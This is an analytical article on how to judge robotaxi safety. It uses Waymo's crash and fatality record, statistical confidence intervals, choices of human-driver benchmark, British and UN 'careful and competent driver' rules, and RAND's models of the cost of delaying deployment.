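- **Tempe, Arizona, September 2025.** An empty Waymo was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist ran into the back of it. Less than a second later another vehicle hit the rider and drove off, according to the company's account in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025). The company's report to NHTSA, which Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces, puts the Waymo's speed at 8 mph.

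The Arizona Daily Star found that the Tempe death was the only one in NHTSA's data on Waymo from June 2025 to May 2026. Those data leave a few months uncovered, but a third death would probably have been noticed, because deaths involving robotaxis attract so much attention.

A pedestrian died in Dallas in August 2026, after the mileage count ended and outside the five areas it covers. FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* reports that a car hit the man as he crossed the street outside a crosswalk and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that the Waymo was empty and slowed before the impact.

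At the national rate, human drivers would have had 2.96 deaths over 271.3 million miles. A fair benchmark counts vehicles in fatal crashes rather than deaths. Police-reported crashes involve about 1.8 vehicles on average. If the same were true of fatal crashes, and each killed one person, the human figure would be about 5.3 vehicles. Fatal crashes often involve only one vehicle, so the right number is probably between three and five.

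National figures are also only a stand-in for the streets where Waymo drives. They include rural roads and freeways, where speeds are higher, and motorcycles, whose death rate per mile is about 20 times the overall rate. But city streets have more pedestrians.

The 3/n formula no longer applies because there have been deaths. An exact 95% Poisson interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2. If the expected number of deaths were 0.24, two or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 7.2, two or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dividing by the mileage gives 0.09 to 2.7 deaths per 100 million miles, with a best estimate of 0.74. Waymo's record is therefore consistent with anything from 92% fewer to 144% more deaths than a benchmark of three expected deaths, or from 95% fewer to 36% more than a benchmark of 5.3.

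Two deaths would be significantly fewer than the number expected with human drivers over the same distance only if that number exceeded 7.2. For this reason, Waymo has published a human benchmark for fatal crashes but has not yet compared its own record with it.

Each death also raises the mileage Waymo needs. The table uses the national rate of 1.09 and the same one-sided 95% limit as the 275-million-mile figure.

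| Deaths in the record | Miles needed to put the upper limit at the human rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

### Involvement and causation

In all three crashes, a human driver or rider hit something first. It would be wrong to exclude these crashes from Waymo's count for that reason without adjusting the human benchmark, which also includes crashes in which drivers were hit while waiting at red lights.

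A fair comparison of causes would count the deaths that Waymo's cars caused and the deaths that human drivers would have caused over the same distance. According to published accounts, Waymo's cars had caused none through June 2026. Human drivers would have caused at most 2.96, counting one driver as the cause of every death. If Waymo's cars caused deaths at that rate, they would still have had a 5% chance of causing none so far. The human figure should be lower, because some deaths are nobody's fault or the victim's own. If drivers caused four fifths of the deaths, the chance of Waymo's cars causing none at the human rate would be 9%. This result is encouraging for Waymo but falls just short of the usual standard of proof.

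It also depends on who decides the cause. Waymo itself provided the account of how its car behaved in Tempe. Axios reported that police determined nobody was at fault in the Dallas crash.

A robotaxi can also contribute to a crash without touching anyone. Understanding AI describes a case from October 2025 in which a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, before the company had cleared that car for freeways. The car stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder, and four vehicles went around it. After more than two minutes, an SUV trying to do the same collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car, so it would not have counted their deaths if they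 had died.

### What serious injuries can show

The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo had three crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would be expected to have had about 58. This is a 95% reduction, with a confidence interval of 85% to 99%. The difference would stop being statistically significant only if Waymo had failed to count about 40 more such crashes.

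The data don't support assuming that deaths have also fallen by 95%. They would have if Waymo's serious crashes were fatal as often as those of human drivers. The estimates above imply that about three to five in every 58 serious crashes by human drivers are fatal, so three serious crashes should produce fewer than 0.3 deaths. Yet under Waymo's definition, its three serious crashes should include both the fatal San Francisco and Tempe crashes. These numbers are tiny, however, and Waymo may still be waiting for police reports on some serious injuries, while a death is rarely in doubt.

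In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Philip Koopman calls the industry's claim that robotaxis already save lives "factually unsupported" and argues that nobody yet knows whether their death rate is as low as that of human drivers. The calculation for deaths supports him. His broader complaint that there is too little data on severe crashes no longer holds for serious injuries, at least on the streets where Waymo has driven most.

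### Do all the miles count equally?

Waymo has changed its software many times over the 271.3 million miles, but the calculations so far treat those miles as a test of a single driver. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026), a study of how insurers should price robotaxi risk, treats each software release as an abrupt change in the risk. A new version may remove an old fault or introduce a new one.

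No release could be shown to have a lower death rate than human drivers from its own miles alone. Even if Waymo had used a single version for all of the first half of 2026 and had no deaths, the upper limit on that version's death rate would be about three per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

The places and vehicles also change. Waymo now operates in cities outside the five areas in its comparison, including Dallas, Las Vegas and Denver. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* describes Denver's first crash involving an empty self-driving car, in August 2026, when a driver pushed another vehicle into the back of a stopped Waymo. Nobody was seriously injured. But the existing record provides almost no evidence about snowy winters like Denver's.

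The car in the Tempe crash was a Jaguar. Waymo also uses a vehicle made by Zeekr. In July 2026, an SUV hit one of these from behind in Las Vegas, and the SUV's driver was hospitalized with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash*. A different vehicle may brake differently, have its sensors in different positions and protect its passengers better or worse.

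Freeways matter most for deaths because a car at 65 mph has nearly five times the kinetic energy of the same car at 30 mph. An error that causes minor damage on a city street can kill someone on a freeway. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handle construction zones, the Arizona Daily Star reported, though NHTSA's data listed no crashes from that cause in Phoenix.

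The Poisson calculation assumes that deaths are independent, but the cars share software, so every car in the fleet may have the same fault. Humanoid Liability cites a December 2025 software recall after Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses illegally. A fault like that could cause several deaths in a short time after millions of safe miles, and an interval calculated from those miles would be too narrow to account for this risk.

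### Using old miles as a prior

Miles driven on earlier releases are still evidence about a new release, because a new release usually keeps most of the previous one. They are weaker evidence than the new release's own miles. In Bayesian statistics, this earlier evidence forms a prior, an estimate that analysts then revise with new data.

One simple method is to count miles from earlier releases, but give them less weight. Suppose that a new release has driven 50 million miles without a death. On that record alone, the upper limit is six deaths per 100 million miles. If the earlier 271.3 million miles and two deaths count at half weight, the combined record is one death in about 186 million miles, and the limit falls to 2.6. At full weight it falls to 2.0, which is still above the human rate. The choice of weight is a judgment. A change to how the car picks up passengers might justify a weight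 near one, while a new method of detecting pedestrians would justify a much lower one.

Jang estimates the weight from the data instead, at least for cities. His estimate for a city is a weighted average of its own crash rate and the rate across all cities. If a city has four crashes per million miles, the overall rate is two, and the city's own rate gets a weight of 0.3, the estimate is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.6. For 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four cities, the weights ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, so every city's estimate relied more on the shared record than on its own. This partial pooling predicted crashes much better than treating each city separately. That supports using old miles to estimate crash rates in general, but most of the 648 crashes were minor. The weight on a city's own record depends on how many crashes it has had, so with at most one death per city, an estimate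 of any city's death rate would come almost entirely from the pooled record.

### What simulation and safety cases can add

Simulation can cover situations that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The simulated car avoided every crash when the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

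The result gives a reason, independent of the mileage, to expect fewer deaths. But Waymo ran the test itself, and the result depends on how accurately the simulation reproduces the car's sensors and the reactions of other road users. The test also began with crashes that people had caused, so it could not reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo prepares one before it releases a configuration for driverless use, and tests each new version against set criteria for the vehicle, its driving and its operation. This handles software changes more directly than mileage can, because engineers can identify what a release alters, rerun the scenarios it affects and explain why old results still apply to the rest. However, a safety case covers only the hazards that engineers have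 thought of. Waymo uses its crash record afterward to check whether the process worked, not as proof that the cars are safe enough.

Kalra wrote in RAND's *When Will We Know Self-Driving Cars Are Safe?* (2016) that no simulation or model could prove safety either. Kalra and Paddock expected that some of the evidence could come only from using the cars, though this doesn't settle whether companies should deploy them before they have proof. They proposed pilot programs in which companies, insurers and government would share liability, with scheduled reviews at which regulators would change the safety requirements based on the results.

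## Which human driver should the system be compared with?

Waymo's human benchmark is the average of everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on similar roads in the same places. That includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and people in old cars without automatic braking. An ADS could therefore crash less often than the average driver but more often than a sober, attentive one.

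### Removing impaired drivers from the average

Impaired driving matters most for deaths. Alcohol plays a part in 41% of American fatal crashes, according to Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report. The broader category of human error contributed to 88% of the collisions recorded in Great Britain in 2020, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety rules. But an attentive driver would not avoid all of those collisions, since sober and alert people also misjudge gaps and overlook cyclists.

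To remove impaired drivers from a benchmark, we need their share of crashed vehicles (s) and of miles driven (m). If the overall crash rate is R, the rate for everyone else is R × (1 − s) / (1 − m).

If impaired drivers were at the wheel of 25% of the vehicles in injury crashes but drove 5% of the miles, excluding them would lower Waymo's human benchmark from 3.77 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles to 2.98 (3.77 × 0.75 / 0.95). Waymo's own rate of 0.67 would then be 77% below the benchmark instead of 82%.

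This calculation's benchmark still includes the vehicles of sober drivers hit by drunk drivers. If those vehicles made up another 15% of the total, removing them too would lower the benchmark to 2.38 and Waymo's advantage to 72%. But removing them would be unfair to Waymo, because its cars share the road with drunk drivers and can't avoid all of them.

These shares are only illustrative, and m is especially hard to measure because police investigate only the drivers who crash. But Waymo's lead on injuries doesn't depend on the exact values. With m at 5%, impaired drivers would have to account for 83% of the vehicles in injury crashes for the benchmark to fall to Waymo's rate.

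The effect on deaths could be much larger. If we removed 41% of deaths and assumed that drivers who had been drinking covered 2% of the miles, the national rate would fall from 1.09 to 0.66 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with no deaths would then have to drive about 460 million miles, rather than 275 million, to show that its death rate was no higher than the human rate. This calculation is deliberately strict because it also removes deaths in crashes where a drunk driver hit a sober one.

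### Newer cars and paid drivers

Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), worked with Waymo on a comparison that separates newer cars from the rest. The comparison, described in Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024), covers liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. A liability claim is a demand that the driver's side pay for damage or injury to someone else, so the researchers used claims as a proxy for crashes that were the driver's fault. Their second benchmark consisted of the latest generation of cars, which have driver assistance features such as automatic braking.

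| Human benchmark | Property-damage claims against Waymo | Bodily-injury claims against Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 88% fewer | 92% fewer |
| Drivers of latest-generation cars | 86% fewer | 90% fewer |

Waymo had 12% as many property-damage claims as all drivers and 14% as many as drivers of newer cars, so drivers of newer cars had about 86% (12/14) as many as all drivers. For bodily-injury claims, the figures are 8% and 10%, which gives a ratio of about 80%. Both ratios are rough because the percentages are rounded, and people who buy new cars may also drive differently. Still, having a newer car seems to account for only a small part of the difference between the average driver and Waymo.

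Claims don't depend on crash reports, and they mostly exclude crashes in which someone runs into a stationary Waymo. That exclusion may be one reason these reductions are larger than the 82% for all injury crashes. But Waymo supplied the data on its own cars, and the study covers less than a tenth of the miles they have now driven. Claims can also take a long time to arrive and settle. Neither human group excludes drunk or distracted drivers, so the study can't show how Waymo compares with an attentive person in a new car.

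A robotaxi could also be compared with professional drivers, since many of its passengers would otherwise have taken an Uber. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* gives 15.5 crashes per million miles for Uber's human drivers in San Francisco and 14.1 for Waymo's early driverless cars there. Waymo's figure is based on only about 14 crashes in a million miles, so its long-run rate could have been anywhere from about 8 to 24. Waymo also had to report trivial contacts that an Uber driver might never have mentioned. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether Waymo drove better than Uber's drivers at the time, and Waymo's cars have changed a great deal since.

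People who are paid to drive aren't necessarily skilled drivers. Uber drivers may know the streets well, but they may also work long hours and watch an app for their next passenger. Police drivers or driving examiners would be a more demanding benchmark, but they drive far fewer miles, so their rate of serious crashes is harder to measure.

### A simulated driver who never looks away

Waymo simulates a driver who is always sober and always watching the right part of the road, because nobody can recruit a group of people like that. It calls the model NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". The conflict is the developing situation that could end in a crash, such as a car starting to turn across the driver's path.

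The model's most important setting is the driver's response time. In a laboratory, researchers can start timing when a red light comes on, but real hazards often have no clear starting point. If the car ahead slows gradually, for instance, it is hard to know when its braking became a reason to act. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) addresses this by starting the timing when the driver first sees something that contradicts their expectations. Evidence of a problem then accumulates until the driver responds.

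The time that this evidence takes to build up is called the ramp-up time. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that Waymo fits a straight line to data from human drivers whose eyes were on the road when a conflict began:

response time = a + b × ramp-up time

With invented values of 0.3 seconds for a and 0.6 for b, the simulated driver would respond after 0.48 seconds to a pedestrian who jumps into the road (a ramp-up time of 0.3 seconds) and after 1.5 seconds to a car ahead that slows gradually (a ramp-up time of two seconds). Real people vary, so the full model is a distribution around the line. Lowering a makes the simulated driver respond faster in every situation, which is similar to choosing a quicker percentile of the human population.

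Waymo then runs its own software and NIEON through the same simulated conflicts, all started by other road users, and compares how many collisions each has and how many of those would injure someone. Waymo chooses a, so it also chooses how hard the test is.

Waymo's software avoided 82% of reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler when it took the responding driver's place. Interpreting that figure requires a model of an attentive driver, such as NIEON, for comparison. The software would have a clear advantage over an attentive driver if NIEON avoided 60% of the same crashes, but it would be worse if NIEON avoided 90%.

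NIEON is a stricter benchmark than the average driver in one respect, because no real driver stays perfectly attentive for a whole year. But the comparison starts only when a conflict does, so it measures how well a driver responds to the conflict, not whether a more cautious driver would have avoided it by slowing down earlier.

### The Santa Monica collision

On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened the agency's investigation, the child ran toward the school from behind a double-parked SUV, with other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles nearby. Waymo reported that the child had minor injuries. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* cites federal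 records showing one earlier case of a Waymo touching a child.

Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) quotes Waymo's account that the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Based on its own modeling, Waymo estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The difference matters a great deal to the child, because a car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph.

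The claim is plausible. If both drivers brake at 7 meters per second squared, a hard stop on dry pavement, slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 meters and slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 meters. The simulated human must then have begun braking about 2.3 meters later than the Waymo. A car at 17 mph covers that distance in 0.3 seconds, and a computer could easily respond that much sooner than a person.

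However, the comparison starts both drivers at 17 mph. For a given braking rate, stopping distance is proportional to the square of the speed, so the Waymo could have stopped in the space it had from a speed of up to √(17² − 6²), or about 15.9 mph. This doesn't depend on the braking rate. If the car had been going 15 mph when the child appeared at the same distance, it would have stopped in time. Even the slower-reacting human would have stopped from 10 mph.

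NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given the nearby school and children. Waymo's model doesn't address that question. A careful driver who saw a crossing guard and a row of double-parked cars might have expected a child to run out and slowed to 10 mph, or might have thought 17 mph was slow enough. Anyone deciding which is more likely would need to know how people drive past that school, as well as how fast they can brake.

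Waymo chose the model, supplied its inputs and announced the result. It called the model "peer-reviewed", according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026), but peer review of a model doesn't cover each later use of it. To check the 14 mph figure, an outsider would need the car's sensor logs, the moment the child first became visible, and the response times Waymo assumed. Attentive drivers differ, so an outsider would also want the range of impact speeds the model gives. NHTSA is best placed to do this check, because it can demand the records.

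### The "careful and competent" driver in British law

The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that British law already uses a careful and competent driver as its benchmark for human driving. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* extends this benchmark to automated vehicles. Section 2 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles that aims to ensure that authorized vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes British roads safer than they would otherwise be.

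The benchmark was controversial. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had consulted on three options:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a crash through his own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

All respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed on other points. In a later government consultation, 56% supported the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents thought the standard was too low for a machine, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet it.

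In draft principles published on June 17, 2026, the Department for Transport considers a careful and competent driver to be better than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted and people who can drive well but don't always do so. The draft only requires vehicles to match the careful and competent driver. The department argues that nobody has defined a higher standard and that inventing one would delay the vehicles' benefits.

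Most of the ten draft principles describe behavior, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather, and taking care around children and other vulnerable people. Under the tenth, a company that compares its vehicle with human drivers should use data representing British drivers who are unimpaired, not distracted and following the rules, in comparable places and conditions. A comparison with the whole driving population, such as Waymo's crash benchmark, would need an adjustment like the one worked out above to meet this standard.

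The department rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It expects early British fleets to be too small to produce statistically significant results, and crash figures become available only after a vehicle has been authorized. Both points are correct, so examiners will first judge a vehicle mainly by how it behaves in tests. Those tests probably won't reveal a fault that occurs once in 50 million miles. The Act partly makes up for this by requiring ministers to monitor the fleet and report on its performance each year.

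Section 2 was not in force in August 2026, so none of this applies yet. The consultation closed on September 9, and the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the government to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027. Both Houses must approve it before ministers can authorize any vehicle under the Act.

### The same driver in the UN rules

In June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approved two versions of the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognize each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 becomes binding in a country only after it passes into domestic law, as Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains for Canada.

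The draft global regulation requires an ADS to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", which is nearly the same benchmark as Britain's. It does not separately require an ADS to outperform the average driver.

*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) said the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but Regulation No. 185 is still a draft. According to a United Nations notice (2026), it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months of July 30, 2026, and would then enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

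Regulators also have yet to agree on how to test for a competent and careful driver. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and ADS developers, complained to NHTSA that the phrase lacks objective measurement criteria. The group would prefer pass marks for specific scenarios. American safety standards must be measurable because manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the complaint is fair, though carmakers also have an interest in rules they can be sure of passing. In May 2026, Britain proposed guidance that would let each manufacturer explain how it applied the standard, using either a reference driver or a set of behaviors (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026).

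UN Regulation No. 157 (2021), which covers a level 3 lane-keeping system, already uses the reference-driver method. Regulators simulate a skilled and attentive driver in a scenario such as another car cutting in. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, the collision counts as preventable and the automated system must avoid it too. The method gives a clear answer, but only for the scenarios that someone has written down. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) points out that the regulation describes its three types of scenario with fixed sets of numbers and doesn't examine that choice. A real car that swerves, hesitates and then cuts in may be harder to avoid than a simulated one that moves across at a steady speed.

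Judging by behavior accounts for more of careful driving, such as slowing down near a school, but the result depends more on the examiner. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. That seems much more demanding than the British draft's definition, an unimpaired driver who follows the rules. Two manufacturers could therefore claim to meet the same UN standard after comparing their systems with quite different drivers.

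The guidance is due for a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A UN working group meeting in The Hague in December 2026 still has the assessment of competent and careful driving on its agenda.

### Average or careful?

The argument for comparing an ADS with the average driver is that it replaces real people, including drunk ones. If a system causes less harm than the driving it replaces, which engineers call a positive risk balance, keeping it off the road until it matches an ideal driver means more injuries in the meantime. Positive risk balance is only one of several tests that Koopman and Widen, among others, have proposed.

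The effect of an ADS on crashes also depends on whose driving it replaces, which may not be average. Suppose that sober drivers cover 95% of the miles and crash three times per million miles, while impaired drivers cover the other 5% and crash 23 times per million miles. The average is 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 23, or four crashes per million miles. An ADS that crashes 3.5 times per million miles would reduce crashes by 12.5% if it replaced all driving. If only sober drivers switched to it, crashes on their trips would rise by 17%, whereas if only impaired drivers switched, crashes on their trips would fall by 85%.

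The right benchmark for the total effect on safety is therefore the mix of driving that the system replaces, which may be safer or more dangerous than average. A robotaxi that picks someone up from a bar at 1 a.m. may prevent a drunk drive home, or it may replace a sober Uber driver.

The argument for comparing the system with a careful driver is that the law holds each person to that standard. A driver who hits a child can't defend himself by pointing out that the average driver, drunks included, crashes more often than he does. It would be odd to hold a company with thousands of cars on the road to a more lenient standard than each of its customers. The careful standard also protects the sober people in the example above, who would be worse off in an ADS that was merely better than the average driver. And it can be applied to a single event, such as the approach to the school in Santa Monica,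 whereas we can learn very little about such an event from a crash rate over millions of miles.

The weakness of the careful-driver benchmark is that good behavior in a test doesn't guarantee few crashes on the road. That is a reason to use both benchmarks, as the British Act does. It uses the careful driver to decide whether a vehicle may drive and whether it drove properly in a particular crash, and the human driving that the fleet replaces to decide whether the fleet is reducing harm.

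The choice of benchmark hardly matters for Waymo's injury record, because Waymo's rate is far below any plausible figure for sober drivers. It could matter a great deal for a company with a weaker record. In the first worked example, removing impaired drivers lowered the benchmark by 21%. A company with an injury rate 20% below the overall average could truthfully advertise that its cars were safer than human drivers, even though their injury rate would be slightly higher than that of sober drivers.

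## Is a lower average crash rate enough to call a system safe?

Positive risk balance is the criterion that an ADS should cause less harm than the human driving it replaces. It became influential in 2017, when an ethics commission of the German transport ministry wrote that licensing an automated system was justified only if the system could be expected to meet this criterion. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, agree that every ADS should meet it but argue that this is not enough, because an average can hide harm to particular groups, careless driving in particular cases, and faults that affect many cars at once.

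### The argument for accepting an imperfect system

People who judge an ADS by its reliability relative to human drivers usually argue as follows:

1. Human driving kills and injures a great many people.
2. The ADS causes less harm per mile.
3. The ADS replaces human driving.
4. If regulators wait until the ADS is nearly perfect, people will go on driving in the meantime.

It follows that waiting costs lives, so regulators should allow the ADS as soon as it is safer than human drivers.

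Human driving is clearly harmful. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). There is strong evidence that Waymo's ADS has fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on city streets, but the evidence that it reduces deaths is not yet strong.

Even so, a lower crash rate doesn't prove that the software drives better than a person would drive the same car. Koopman and Widen call this problem a risk subsidy. Suppose that the average car has 100 crashes over some distance. A new car with automatic emergency braking has 80 when a person drives it and 90 when the ADS does. The ADS has 10% fewer crashes than the average car but 12.5% more than a person driving the same car. They cite Goodall (2023), who estimated that early users of one automation feature crashed 11% more often with the feature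 on than off.

That feature needed constant supervision, so the figure doesn't apply directly to level 4. Waymo's advantage over drivers of the newest cars is also far too large for better equipment to explain. But a risk subsidy could account for all of a 10% advantage.

### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared letting consumers buy automated cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until the cars are 75% or 90% safer. Over 15 years, the 10% policy saved more lives in nearly all the conditions they tried, as Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports. Over 30 years, waiting never saved more lives, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

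RAND describes two of the 500 scenarios in detail. In the first, automated cars 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. By 2035 they are about 90% safer, and after 40 years they account for 80% of U.S. road miles. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, so they reach 80% of miles in 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

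*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) explains that the user chooses the inputs for these scenarios, so they are not forecasts. The inputs include how much travel grows, how fast automated cars spread and improve, whether they lead people to travel more, how the safety of ordinary cars changes, and whether owners can upgrade older automated cars. From these, the model estimates yearly deaths with and without automated cars.

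RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, an automated vehicle company, and had worked on Google's driverless car project. It said that neither he nor those companies influenced the report. Readers can check how the result depends on the inputs, so they don't have to rely on that assurance.

### Which assumptions produce the result

A simplified version of the model is enough to see what matters. Suppose that 37,000 Americans would die on the roads every year without automated cars. Then:

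lives saved in a year = 37,000 × share of miles driven by automated cars × reduction in their death rate

If the share and the reduction both grow in a straight line, the cars released in 2020 drive 20% of all miles in 2030 and are 63% safer than human drivers, which saves about 4,700 lives that year. By 2070, the 2020 release saves a total of 777,000 lives and the 2040 release saves 400,000. Both totals are lower than RAND's, which allow for growth in travel, but the ratio between them is almost the same. The table adds three other cases.

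| Year of release | Safety at release, compared with human drivers | Years to reach 80% of miles | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10% safer, rising to 90% by 2035 | 40 | 777,000 |
| 2020 | 10% more dangerous, rising to 90% safer by 2035 | 40 | 771,000 |
| 2025 | 90% safer | 40 | 666,000 |
| 2025 | 90% safer | 30 | 799,000 |
| 2040 | 90% safer | 30 | 400,000 |

Automated cars that began 10% more dangerous than human drivers would save almost as many lives by 2070 as cars that began 10% safer. They would cause only about 28 extra deaths before they became safer than human drivers, because few people would own one at first.

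The argument would therefore also justify selling cars that are less safe than human drivers, which most of its supporters don't want. Koopman and Widen object that selling such cars exposes today's road users to extra risk for the sake of future ones, who may never receive the promised benefit. A supporter who accepts this objection must require the cars to be safer than human drivers from the start, even though that requirement adds little to the number of lives saved.

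The length of the delay matters much more. A 20-year delay halves the number of lives saved, while a five-year delay reduces it by 14%. If buyers adopt the safer cars faster, the five-year delay saves slightly more lives than no delay. Kalra and Groves recognized that waiting might cause few additional deaths if the cars could improve rapidly without widespread deployment, but they judged this implausible.

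Waymo's driverless robotaxis have covered less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year, but their injury crash rate is already 82% below the human benchmark. That gap has barely changed over the latest 100 million miles, though Waymo's expansion onto harder streets could have hidden an improvement.

Waymo chooses where its cars drive and doesn't sell them to consumers. A rule requiring robotaxis to be 75% safer than human drivers probably wouldn't have delayed Waymo by close to 20 years, though Kalra and Groves may still be right about cars that must handle all roads and weather.

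Early release could also set the technology back. Kalra told RAND that a backlash against one crash could "grind the industry to a halt", and that the right threshold probably lies between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. In the simplified model, suppose that a bad crash after a 2020 release might keep automated cars off the roads until 2050, and that waiting until 2025 would remove this risk. Assuming adoption is equally fast in each case, releasing the cars in 2020 would save more lives on average than waiting only if the chance of such a backlash was below about 17%.

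### Which trips does the system replace?

In September 2026, Waymo wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injuries because of its cars. The figure is the human benchmark of 1,023 injury crashes minus Waymo's 182, counting at least one injured person per crash. It assumes that average human drivers would otherwise have driven all of Waymo's miles.

Some of Waymo's miles add traffic, because cars drive empty to pickups and some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home. If a third of the miles were additional, the human driving they replaced would have caused about 682 injury crashes, not 1,023. The number of injury crashes avoided would fall from 841 to 500, which is still large.

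The effect of robotaxis on transit use matters more if they are only slightly safer than human drivers. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen point out that mass transit is far safer than human-driven cars, so robotaxis that draw passengers from it could increase total deaths. Losing passengers could also weaken transit's finances and lead people to use less safe alternatives.

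Suppose transit is a tenth as risky per mile as a human-driven car. A robotaxi that is 10% safer than a human driver does more harm than good if over 11% of its passenger miles replace transit trips. For a robotaxi that is 80% safer, the figure is 89%. Waymo has announced rewards for passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area who connect its rides with public transit, so some of its trips may bring passengers to trains and buses. Nobody can calculate the net effect without a count of the trips people would otherwise have made.

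A growing fleet can also have more crashes each year even as its crash rate per mile falls. Crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, although the rate per mile was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The city becomes safer only if the robotaxis replace enough human driving to prevent more crashes than they are involved in.

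### When one group bears more of the risk

Total harm can fall while harm to one group rises, which Koopman and Widen call risk transfer. They cite a 2020 European Commission ethics report, which held that automated vehicles should not increase the risk to any category of road user, even if they reduce total risk.

The table gives invented figures for an ADS that protects people in vehicles well but is poor at noticing pedestrians.

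| People injured per billion miles | Human drivers | ADS | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 850 | 340 | 60% fewer |
| Pedestrians | 100 | 150 | 50% more |
| Cyclists | 50 | 30 | 40% fewer |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 520 | 48% fewer |

With the ADS, someone who walks everywhere faces 50% more risk from each mile of traffic and gets none of the protection inside the cars. But banning the ADS would mean 50 fewer injured pedestrians, 510 more injured occupants and 20 more injured cyclists.

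There are usually options between banning a system and doing nothing. If the company could cut pedestrian injuries from 150 to 90 by making its cars drive more slowly near crossings, it would have little excuse for not doing so. British safety regulation often requires risks to be kept as low as reasonably practicable, and without that change this ADS would fail the requirement despite its low average crash rate.

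Waymo's cars have far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists than human drivers do, so its record does not follow this pattern. If we treat the human benchmarks as exact, the 95% confidence intervals for the reductions are 84% to 97% for pedestrians, 74% to 94% for cyclists and 63% to 92% for motorcyclists, so chance alone can't plausibly explain any of them.

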